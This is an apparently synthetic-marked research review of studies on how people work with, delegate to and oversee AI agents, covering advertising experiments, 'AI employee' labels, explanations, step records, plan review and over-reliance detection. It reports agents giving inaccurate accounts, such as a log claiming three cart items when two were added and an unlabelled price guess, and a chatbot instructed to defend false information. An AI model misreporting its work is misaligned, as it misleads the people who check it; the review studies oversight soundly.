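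Most of the paired employees hardly knew each other, and they would not have to live with the results of their work together, so the experiment can't show whether the enthusiasm lasts or whether people with AI stop consulting colleagues. The four academics who kept notes on their own chatbot use were also enthusiastic at first but later became frustrated. Procter & Gamble gave money to the Harvard institute involved in the research, and one of the researchers had been a paid consultant for the company.

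### Making advertisements with a person or an AI

In *Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2026), 2,234 people in the United States each spent 40 minutes making online advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The researchers randomly paired each person with another participant or an AI agent. Ju and Aral ran this part of the study in October 2024 and published the latest version of their paper in October 2026.

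The agent ran on a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. Every ten seconds, the software prompted it to act or wait. The agent could write in the chat, edit the text, choose a picture or generate a new one, but only the human could submit an advertisement. People did not learn whether their partner was human until the end, so the results reflect how the partner behaved and what people guessed about it, rather than the effect of being told.

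The teams made 11,024 advertisements in total. People with an AI partner made 50% more per person than people with a human partner. Together with the total, this implies about 5.8 advertisements for a person with an AI and 3.9 for each member of a human pair, or 7.7 for the pair. Two people working together therefore still made more than one person with an AI, but not twice as many.

No participants worked alone, so the experiment can't show how much the agent added to what one person could do. Some of the gap may come from having to coordinate with a stranger. Both members of a human pair also had to confirm each submission, which the agent did not have to do.

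A separate group of 1,168 people rated the advertisements on seven-point scales. Those made with AI scored 0.32 points higher for text but 0.14 lower for images, and raters were no more likely to say they would click on them. The advertisements made with AI also resembled each other more.

Ju and Aral then ran 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X in January and February 2025, where they appeared nearly five million times. Advertisements with better-rated text got more clicks, and readers spent longer on the report. Advertisements with better-rated images had a lower cost per click, but Ju and Aral describe this result as marginal and not statistically significant in their introduction, and omit that caution from the abstract. The advertisements performed about equally well whichever kind of team had made them, though producing more of them may still be useful to an advertiser.

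The records of the sessions show more about how people worked with their partners. Those with an AI partner:

- sent 56% more messages
- made 73% fewer direct edits to the text
- delegated 17% more of the writing, by the paper's measure
- used a 24% higher share of their messages for the content of the work and how to do it.

Human pairs devoted a 23% higher share of their messages to social and emotional remarks, such as building rapport, than human-AI pairs did. People working with an AI directed their partner more and did less of the writing themselves, even though nobody had told them it was an AI. Those who guessed correctly chatted less and focused more on the task.

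Ju and Aral measured delegation as the share of text that came from the partner, so a headline that the agent rewrote counted as delegated even if the person had not asked for the change. They attributed text to the agent when more than ten characters appeared at once, so they could have mistaken text that a person pasted in for the agent's.

People who kept to the task with an AI partner made more and better advertisements than people who were more sociable with it. In human pairs, sociable conversation went with higher productivity. Ju and Aral assigned the partners at random, but not the style of conversation, so style may not explain these differences. Someone who is good at writing advertisements may give clear instructions and have little need to chat. Someone whose agent keeps doing the wrong thing may express more frustration, which would count as an emotional message.

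Participants earned nine dollars, with a chance of a $100 prize, and would never work with the same partner again. The Google employees' complaints about Team Agent could hardly arise here, because the chat included no boss and no third colleague who might leave a request to the agent. A sociable remark also has little time to have any effect in 40 minutes, whereas in an office it may make someone more willing to help next month.

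### Calling an AI an employee

A third experiment kept the work the same and changed the description of who had produced it. For *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, 23% of whom said their company listed AI agents on a chart of its organisation or workflow. A week later, 813 of the managers completed the experiment and passed an attention check. They had 20 minutes to find errors in five job descriptions or budget documents.

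The researchers randomly gave each manager one of three accounts of where the drafts came from. Some managers read that they had used an AI tool. Others read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them. The rest read that the drafts came from Alex, a human employee in the same position.

A *Harvard Business Review* article by members of the team brought the experiment wide attention in May 2026. Boston Consulting Group, where several of them work, published a summary, *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026). It says that managers found 18% fewer errors when the AI was an "employee". A magazine article, *AI agents are not your “coworkers”* (O’Donnell, 2026), adds that managers were 44% more likely to pass questionable work on for further review. Both pieces present these as results for managers in general.

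The draft of the paper from March 2026 shows that they are not. Across all 813 managers, the label had no statistically significant effect on any main outcome. The large effects appeared only among managers whose companies already listed AI agents on a chart:

| Outcome | Average with "AI tool" label, companies with AI on the chart | Change with "AI employee" label, same companies | Change with "AI employee" label, other companies |
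|---|---|---|---|
| Review accuracy (F1, out of 100) | 44 | −7 | +1.5 |
| Errors caught | 37% | −7 points | +1.5 points |
| Asked for another review at a cost | 50% | +22 points | −3 points |
| Responsibility assigned to oneself | 51% | −9 points | +0.5 points |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI | 19% | +8 points | +2 points |

F1 combines the share of errors that a manager caught with the share of flagged passages that were errors. Suppose a manager flags ten passages in documents that contain 20 errors, and seven of the flags are correct. The manager has caught 35% of the errors and been right 70% of the time, so the F1 score is 2 × 0.35 × 0.70 ÷ (0.35 + 0.70), or about 47 out of 100.

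The draft reports a 16% fall in accuracy, which is 7 points out of 44. The 18% quoted in the press is probably the fall in errors caught, taken from a different version of the analysis. In the March draft, that fall is about 19%. The 44% figure is correct for this subgroup, since 22 points is 44% of 50%. The Star's *We're only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026) and Dunham's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* (2026) are among the reports that got the condition right.

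The subgroup is also fairly small, with about 190 managers, or just over 60 for each description, if its share was the same in the experiment as in the survey. The results are unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the true effects could be much smaller or larger.

Companies had decided for themselves whether to put AI on their organisation charts. Those that had were larger on average, and more of their participants were in lower-level management. Wiles and colleagues checked whether company size, industry or the managers' own use of AI could explain the results, and none of them produced the same pattern. Some other difference between the companies could still explain the results. The experiment therefore shows how the label affects managers in companies that already use it, but not what would happen if another company adopted it.

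The instructions also differed in more than one word. In the finance version, managers in the tool group read that they had "recently started using" the tool, while ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months. This difference in time alone seems unlikely to explain the result. Managers would have reason to check a new tool more closely than a colleague of six months, but the human Alex had also been there for six months, and managers in the subgroup did not check Alex's work less carefully than the tool's.

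Wiles and colleagues suggest that the label changes who feels responsible. People expect to answer for the results when they use a tool, and managers expect to answer for their human subordinates, but an "AI employee" seems to fit neither case. Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, describes a company with an agent called Kevin, where people respond to errors by asking why Kevin made a mistake. Kevin can't lose a bonus or a job over it, so a person is still responsible for the mistake, even if nobody feels responsible.

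The change in responsibility is a finding about how people relate to an AI, and the change in accuracy shows that this can affect their work. The experiment doesn't prove that the first caused the second, since the label could have affected both separately. The managers had also never worked with ALEX-3. After six months of actually working with it, they would know which mistakes it made, and that experience might matter more than the label.

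The rise in requests for another review is less worrying than the press coverage suggests. Boston University's Insights@Questrom, for example, calls it unnecessary escalation. Nearly all managers asked for a further review when it was free. The 44% comes from a version in which managers earned money for requesting a review if they had caught less than half of the errors, and lost money if they had caught more. Managers in the subgroup caught well under half on average, so asking was often the right decision. By the draft's own measure, the "employee" label raised the subgroup's share of correct decisions about further review by about 17 percentage points. These managers did worse work but were better at recognising when somebody else should look at it, although in a company a further review still takes up a colleague's time.

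The claim that the label makes people fear for their jobs has a similar problem. Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, reports that people in the "AI employee" group were 7% more concerned about being replaced. The March draft finds no such effect. In its survey, managers do worry more in companies whose leaders present AI as a teammate or employee, but those companies may also be automating more jobs.

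### Does success with one task lead to delegation of the next?

An agent's label influences how people judge it, and so does their own experience. The students in Lund said that success made them more willing to delegate, as Baird and Maruping had proposed. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested parts of this idea under controlled conditions.

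Biswas and colleagues had 240 participants use what looked like one AI system to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about pictures. The researchers had scripted the answers, so they controlled how often the AI was right in each task. Participants repeatedly estimated its accuracy and chose whether to accept its answer or act on their own. Each person made 30 of these choices, for a total of 7,200. The researchers call accepting an answer "delegation", though it is closer to what this report calls reliance in the other studies.

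To judge how well people learned from experience, the researchers compared them with Bayes' rule, which specifies how much new evidence should change a belief. Suppose a user expects the AI to be right 70% of the time, and is as sure of this as if they had already seen seven right answers and three wrong ones. The next ten answers include only four right ones. The rule then amounts to adding up the imagined and observed answers:

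(7 + 4) ÷ (10 + 10) = 55%

The user should lower their estimate by 15 points. Participants changed their estimates in the right direction, but by only about half as much as the rule required. At that rate, this user would still expect 62% or 63%. Someone who adjusts slowly will over-rely for a while on an agent that is worse than expected, and under-rely on one that has improved.

Participants also carried their opinion of the AI from one task to the next. For every 10 points higher they rated it at the end of one task, they rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. Someone who finished the grammar task expecting 90% accuracy would start the travel-planning task with an estimate about 9 to 12 points higher than someone who finished expecting 60%.

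Biswas and colleagues argue that a rational user would start afresh with each task, which seems too strict. A company that builds a model with excellent grammar may well have made it good at other things, so a small carry-over between tasks can be reasonable. It becomes a problem when the tasks have little in common.

The more accurate people thought the AI was, the more often they accepted its answers. This supports the idea that success leads to delegation, but the effect works only through people's beliefs about the AI, and it is weaker than one might expect because those beliefs change slowly. The link between belief and acceptance is also a correlation, since the researchers could script the AI's answers but not assign people's beliefs. It is less clear whether confidence in one's own ability matters too. According to the abstract, more confident people relied on the AI less than others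 with the same beliefs about it, but according to the introduction, confidence did not predict people's choices.

The experiment was simpler than most delegation at work. Participants could learn from the AI's right and wrong answers, whereas an office worker may never find out that a report contained an error. The participants also accepted or rejected single answers rather than giving an agent a whole job.

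### Feeling faster and being slower

People can learn from success only if they recognise it, and they may misjudge even how long their own work took. The best-known evidence is a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR decided at random for each task whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

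The programmers expected AI to reduce the time their tasks took by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI than without it. Rogelberg mentions what appears to be this trial and blames the extra time on debugging AI-generated code.

The slowdown no longer reflects current tools, which have improved a great deal. In early 2026, METR reported that a follow-up pointed towards a speed-up. METR did not consider the new estimate reliable, because some programmers no longer wanted to work without AI and held back the tasks for which they would miss it most. Losing these tasks probably made the follow-up underestimate how much AI helps.

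The gap between how long people think a task took and how long it actually took is harder to dismiss, because better tools don't necessarily make people better at judging time. Waiting for an agent may feel shorter than typing, and less tiring work may feel faster. So the students and developers who told interviewers how much time AI saved them could have been describing how much easier the work felt, more than how much faster it went.

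However, people don't always overestimate the benefit of AI. At Procter & Gamble, participants with AI produced better proposals but were about 9 percentage points less likely than the comparison group to expect a place in the top tenth. They may have undervalued work that a chatbot had helped to write. More simply, they may have assumed that all their competitors had the same help, because the organisers had not told them that some people were working without AI.

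## Tests of explanations, plans and other ways to make an agent's work checkable

People who misjudge how well they work with an AI can't easily correct their habits from experience. Many of the field studies therefore recommend software changes that let people see what an agent has done, stop it, or undo its actions. Researchers have tested some of these ideas, mostly in short experiments with tasks simpler than the work in the field studies.

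### What the field studies ask for

Qadri and colleagues make the most detailed recommendations, based on interviews with Team Agent's users. They point out that chat programs and document editors were designed for people, who can explain an edit, take the blame for it and notice when they should undo it. When Team Agent made a chain of mistaken edits to a shared document, its users had no easy way to find and reverse them all. Qadri and colleagues propose marking an agent's actions visibly, letting users undo a whole series of them, and giving agents separate permissions. They also want teams to choose the agent's personality and to give it more autonomy only as it proves itself. The developers surveyed for *From Delegation to Action Approval* also wanted agents that are bounded, observable or reversible.

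Gulay and colleagues propose a different kind of openness, which they call relational transparency. The software would show people how their way of dealing with an AI changes during a conversation. It could alert a user who has gone from giving orders to asking for approval, or summarise such changes afterwards. Companies could also publish "relational nutrition labels" describing how their systems tend to behave towards people. One difficulty is that the software would have to interpret remarks as ambiguous as "I like this idea".

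| Proposal | Evidence so far | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Memory that users can see and correct | Helped individual developers in the MemoSync experiment, but not tried in a team | Partly tested |
| Marked actions, a group undo function and separate permissions | Recommended after the Team Agent interviews | Untested |
| Preview before an agent sends or deletes something | Wanted by 15 of the 20 students who used OpenClaw | Untested |
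| Autonomy released in steps | Improvised by some Google teams, with no comparison group | Untested |
| Personality chosen by the team | Two personalities compared in a classroom, but assigned by the researchers | Partly tested |
| Relational transparency | Prototypes left to future research | Untested |

### An account, a record and a source

Many proposals ask agents to "explain" their work, which can mean providing an account, a record or a source. An account is the model's written justification for its answer. It may give good reasons without describing how the model arrived at the answer. A record lists what the agent did, such as the pages it opened and the commands it ran. A source is something the user can check independently of the model, such as a price list or an invoice.

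A task from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), shown here with invented prices, illustrates the difference. A family with two adults, a five-year-old and a two-year-old wants to know how much annual passes would save them on four visits to an aquarium. The agent finds every price except the five-year-old's day ticket, which it guesses costs $30. It calculates that day tickets would cost 4 × (2 × $40 + $30) = $440. The passes cost $300, so it reports a saving of $140. The child's ticket actually costs $20, so the correct saving is $100.

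| Presentation | What the user sees | How the user could find the error |
|---|---|---|
| Bare result | "You would save $140." | By redoing the whole task |
| Fluent explanation | "Passes are a great choice for your family! Four visits would cost $440 with day tickets, but passes cost only $300. Your two-year-old gets in free." | By redoing most of the task, since the subtraction is correct and the text doesn't mention a guess |
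| Checkable record | Adult ticket: $40 (link). Five-year-old: $30 (**estimate, no price found**). Two-year-old: free (link). Passes: $300 (link). | By looking up one price |

The third version combines a record with sources. It helps only if the software labels the guess as a guess and the user reads the label. In the real study, the agent estimated the child's price in six of the 12 completed attempts. Three participants noticed, but none of the three got the correct answer.

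A record can also contain the model's own account of its work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes how coding agents mix commands and their results with commentary in ordinary language. The commentary may be wrong even if the list of commands is complete. In another task from the aquarium study, an agent ordering food online logged that it had added three items to the cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart contained only two.

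### Why a fluent explanation can mislead

An explanation is useful evidence only if right answers tend to get more convincing explanations than wrong ones. Suppose an agent is right 80% of the time, so the odds that an answer is right are 4 to 1. If 90% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong answers come with a convincing explanation, seeing one should change nothing:

4 × (0.9 ÷ 0.9) = 4, or an 80% chance that the answer is right

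Now suppose the user opens a source, and that sources support 90% of the right answers but only 30% of the wrong ones. A supporting source should then make the user more confident:

4 × (0.9 ÷ 0.3) = 12, or about a 92% chance that the answer is right

Language models are good at justifying wrong answers. To prepare the experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues asked ChatGPT to explain why the correct answer to each question was correct, and then why the incorrect answer was correct. It wrote a paragraph for each. Training on human feedback probably contributes to this, because people tend to prefer longer and more detailed answers. A reader who doesn't know the subject may have little to judge an explanation by except how well it is written.

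### The experiment on explanations and sources

Kim and colleagues had 308 adults in the United States answer eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question, participants saw an answer from an AI called Theta. The researchers had prepared the answers in advance and made half of them wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither. Participants did not learn how accurate Theta was.

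| Shown with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Participants' own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | 45% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 48% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 53% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | 52% |

The third column is the over-reliance rate. In the first row, it is higher than the second column because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong. The last column is accuracy averaged over Theta's right and wrong answers.

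Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong, and made them more confident and less curious. Participants wanted to ask a follow-up question about 65% of the wrong answers that came without an explanation or sources, and about 28% of those that came with an explanation.

Sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones only slightly, and even with sources, participants did little better than chance. Most of them, 189 of 308, never opened a link. People who opened a source for a wrong answer rejected that answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had links but didn't open them. They also spent about twice as long on the question. Because people chose whether to click, some of this difference may exist because more careful people were more likely to click. The sources were real and mostly accurate, so the experiment can't show what happens when a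 model cites a page that is false or irrelevant.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its population figures, 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, put the share at roughly half. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones. People can therefore use an explanation to spot an error, but most missed or ignored contradictions that required only simple arithmetic to find. The contradictions arose by chance in three questions, so other features of those questions may have contributed to the difference.

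A later study, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), had more encouraging results. People checked factual claims with a model's help and could open two passages of evidence for each claim. 64% of participants opened both passages for every claim, and only three never opened any. Explanations did not increase over-reliance, and participants often used the evidence to recognise explanations that were persuasive but misleading.

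The different tasks may explain the contrast. Participants in the later study were asked to check claims against a short passage prepared for them. Kim's participants wanted an answer to a question, and their links led to whole web pages. This suggests that a source should open at the relevant sentence, but neither study tested that directly. Studies have tested sources and explanations on single answers, and found a modest benefit for sources and mixed results for explanations.

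### Records of an agent's steps

An agent may take dozens of steps, so its record is much longer than one of Theta's answers. In three small studies with 12 participants each, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues examined how to present such records. They used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser. Its standard display lists every action with screenshots and summaries, and participants found it wordy and hard to return to after doing something else.

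For the second study, the researchers made three shorter displays by hand. One was a flowchart of the agent's steps, and another was a written summary whose phrases linked to screenshots. The third, called a specification, listed the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions, much like the line about the child's ticket in the aquarium example. Participants used each display to judge two wrong answers and one right one.

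People identified 9 of 23 wrong answers with the flowchart, 12 of 23 with the linked summary and 15 of 23 with the specification. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed between displays and may not have been equally difficult. People also took longest with the specification, about nine minutes per wrong answer.

Participants' comments are more informative than these counts. Several accepted a wrong answer because the agent's approach looked sensible. One explained, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." A flowchart makes it easy to see that the agent visited the right website, but not that it copied the wrong number from that site. Yet people who had only the specification felt lost without the order of the steps and went back to the full record more often.

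The researchers then built a display that combined the specification with the steps. People using it found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than people who missed one with the standard display. The researchers write that describing and summarising an agent's steps can create "an illusion of accountability".

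*From Watching to Steering* (2026) reports better results for a visual display of a coding agent's steps. The researchers took ten records from real coding sessions and wrote a multiple-choice question about each, such as where an error was or what had caused it. People answered more accurately and faster with the display than with the agent's ordinary text log. But people who are asked about an error already know there is one, while at work they would first have to suspect it.

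*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) shows why that matters. In this experiment, 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes failed visibly and sometimes produced work with a hidden defect. Participants often missed the hidden defects while feeling very confident. Some ran only general checks that could not have revealed the problem, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. In the aquarium example, redoing the subtraction would be a general check, because it confirms the agent's result whatever the child's ticket costs. Displays of an agent's steps have been partly tested, and they can save time and help people locate an error they are looking for, but there is little evidence that they help people notice more errors unprompted.

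### Changing the plan before the agent starts

If an agent's mistakes are hard to find afterwards, people could try to prevent them by checking its plan before it acts. A study by He and colleagues tested this with 248 participants recruited online. The agent, which ran on GPT-3.5, did six everyday tasks in a simulation, including paying a credit card bill, booking a television repair and buying flights. It first wrote a plan with numbered steps, then turned each main step into one action.

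The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four groups. The first group could add, delete, split or rewrite steps in the agent's plan. The second could not change the plan, but checked each action as the agent proposed it and could approve it, comment on it or replace it with their own. The third group could edit the plan and check the actions, and the fourth only watched and judged the results.

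People did get involved. Of the 121 who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, and they deleted steps about twice as often as they added them. Whether this helped depended on where the fault was:

| Task | What was wrong | Only watched | Checked actions | Edited plan | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency twice | The plan put both exchanges in one step, so the agent made only one | 0% correct | 0% | 10% | 13% |
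| Set and change alarms | Nothing, the plan was good | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | The plan was good, but the agent often chose an unsuitable itinerary | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average of all six tasks | | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Editing let a few people repair the currency plan, but others damaged the alarm plan, which had been fine. Checking the agent's actions helped with the trip task because the mistake appeared only when the agent chose an itinerary. Across all six tasks, the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

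The main obstacle was that plans could look plausible even when they failed. In the two groups that couldn't edit, 80% to 89% of people trusted the currency plan, although it never produced a correct result. Across the experiment, the correlation between a plan's quality and people's trust in it was only 0.06. One participant said, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

The measure of calibrated trust used by He and colleagues is somewhat harsh. It counts trust in any imperfect plan as a mistake, even when the plan usually leads to the right result. When nobody intervened, the agent paid the credit card bill correctly 78% of the time from an imperfect plan.

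Even when its plan had the highest rating, the agent failed in 235 of 717 cases, or about a third. In nearly half of these failures, it chose the right kind of action but filled in a detail wrongly, a mistake nobody could have found by reading the plan.

Editing plans also made the work more mentally demanding, rushed and frustrating, and checking actions took more effort. The researchers expected the study to take 30 minutes, and paid people who did both for an extra ten. People who got involved in these ways were less confident, but no better at telling which plans and results to trust. People with more experience of automatic assistants were slightly worse at judging the results.

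Current agents are far more capable than GPT-3.5 and would easily exchange currency twice. The rule of one action per step was specific to this system, and participants couldn't return to the plan once the agent had started. But a stronger model's flawed plans may be harder to recognise. The result also affects how to interpret the frequent rejection of plans in Claude Code's usage records, because people can be willing to change a plan without knowing what is wrong with it. Plan review was tested in a simulation, where it helped with some faults but did harm when the plan had none.

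### Making people stop and think

Software can also interrupt people before they accept an answer, using what researchers call cognitive forcing functions. A program might hide its answer until users have written their own, or make them wait to see it. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that these designs reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

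Reducing over-reliance can also lead users to reject more right answers. In the earlier example of 100 answers, a user accepted 77 of 80 right answers and 18 of 20 wrong ones, making 79 correct choices. Suppose a warning makes this user more suspicious of every answer, and they now accept 62 right answers and 14 wrong ones. Over-reliance falls from 90% to 70%, but the user makes only 68 correct choices, accepting 62 right answers and rejecting 6 wrong ones.

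*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a randomised experiment in which 400 people solved logic problems and estimated numbers from images. The researchers tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of words the model was uncertain about, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each method reduced over-reliance in at least some conditions, but generally none made people better at choosing which answers to accept. Some people became more confident after choosing badly. *PaperTrail* (2026), which reviews the same kind of work, adds that highlighting uncertainty and withholding direct answers often slow people down.

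Whether the time is worth it depends on how serious an error would be. If a 30-second pause for each of 100 answers prevents four errors, the user spends 50 minutes, or 12.5 minutes per error prevented. That is worthwhile to prevent a payment to the wrong account, but too long to prevent a clumsy sentence in a draft. Frequent prompts could also cause approval fatigue, so it seems sensible to save them for actions that are hard or impossible to undo.

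A gentler approach is to change the explanation so that it no longer argues for one decision. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared several kinds of supporting information for judging an AI's answers, including explanations that recommended a decision. It suggests that a model could present the case for and against instead, and cites evidence that this may reduce over-reliance without eliminating it. The experiments described here tested prompts to reflect only on single pieces of advice, not on people supervising an agent through a long task. The prompts slowed people down and reduced their goodwill.

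### Detecting over-reliance from behaviour

Prompts would annoy people less if they appeared only when someone was being careless. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* looked for signs of carelessness in people's mouse and keyboard use. With a chatbot's help, 77 people ranked items for survival on the moon and in a desert, summarised a scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to give plausible false information and defend it if challenged. A person's over-reliance score was higher the more of this false information ended up in their work. For the ranking task, the score also took into account how well they did without the chatbot.

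A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting. The researchers cut the recordings into segments of 10 to 60 seconds and used software to group similar ones. They then looked for groups that came mainly from people with high or low scores, and described five patterns:

- **Copying:** when planning the trip, people with high scores copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. People with low scores did so one to three times and sometimes edited the text afterwards.
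- **Reading the task:** people with low scores spent time reading the instructions or article before they turned to the chatbot.
- **Switching:** when ranking items, people with high scores went back to the chatbot for each item. The others read its answer once and then worked independently.
- **Editing:** people with high scores scrolled quickly to a prominent part of the page and pasted a long text, while people with low scores made small changes to particular words.
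- **Hesitating:** some people with high scores paused and questioned the chatbot, but then accepted its defence. One wrote that "it convinced me".

The last pattern shows the risk of asking a model to check its own work. These people suspected a mistake, but they consulted the system that had made it.

The paper suggests a response to each pattern. For example, the software could highlight names and numbers in pasted text, ask people to confirm the goal of the task before their first prompt, or limit how fast they can scroll. The researchers tested none of these responses and say they have too little data to build a model that predicts over-reliance.

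A working detector would also produce many false alarms. Suppose people are over-relying in 10 of 100 sessions, and the detector flags 80% of these and 20% of the others. It would give 8 correct warnings and 18 false ones. Quick copying was always risky in the experiment because the researchers had planted errors in every task, but at work, quickly copying text from a reliable system may be a good use of time.

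Agents often edit files themselves, so the user has nothing to copy and paste. A detector of over-reliance would need other signs, such as whether the user opened the changed files or ran a test that could have failed. Detecting it from behaviour has been partly tested, since the patterns come from an experiment with chatbots, but the warnings based on those patterns have not been tested.
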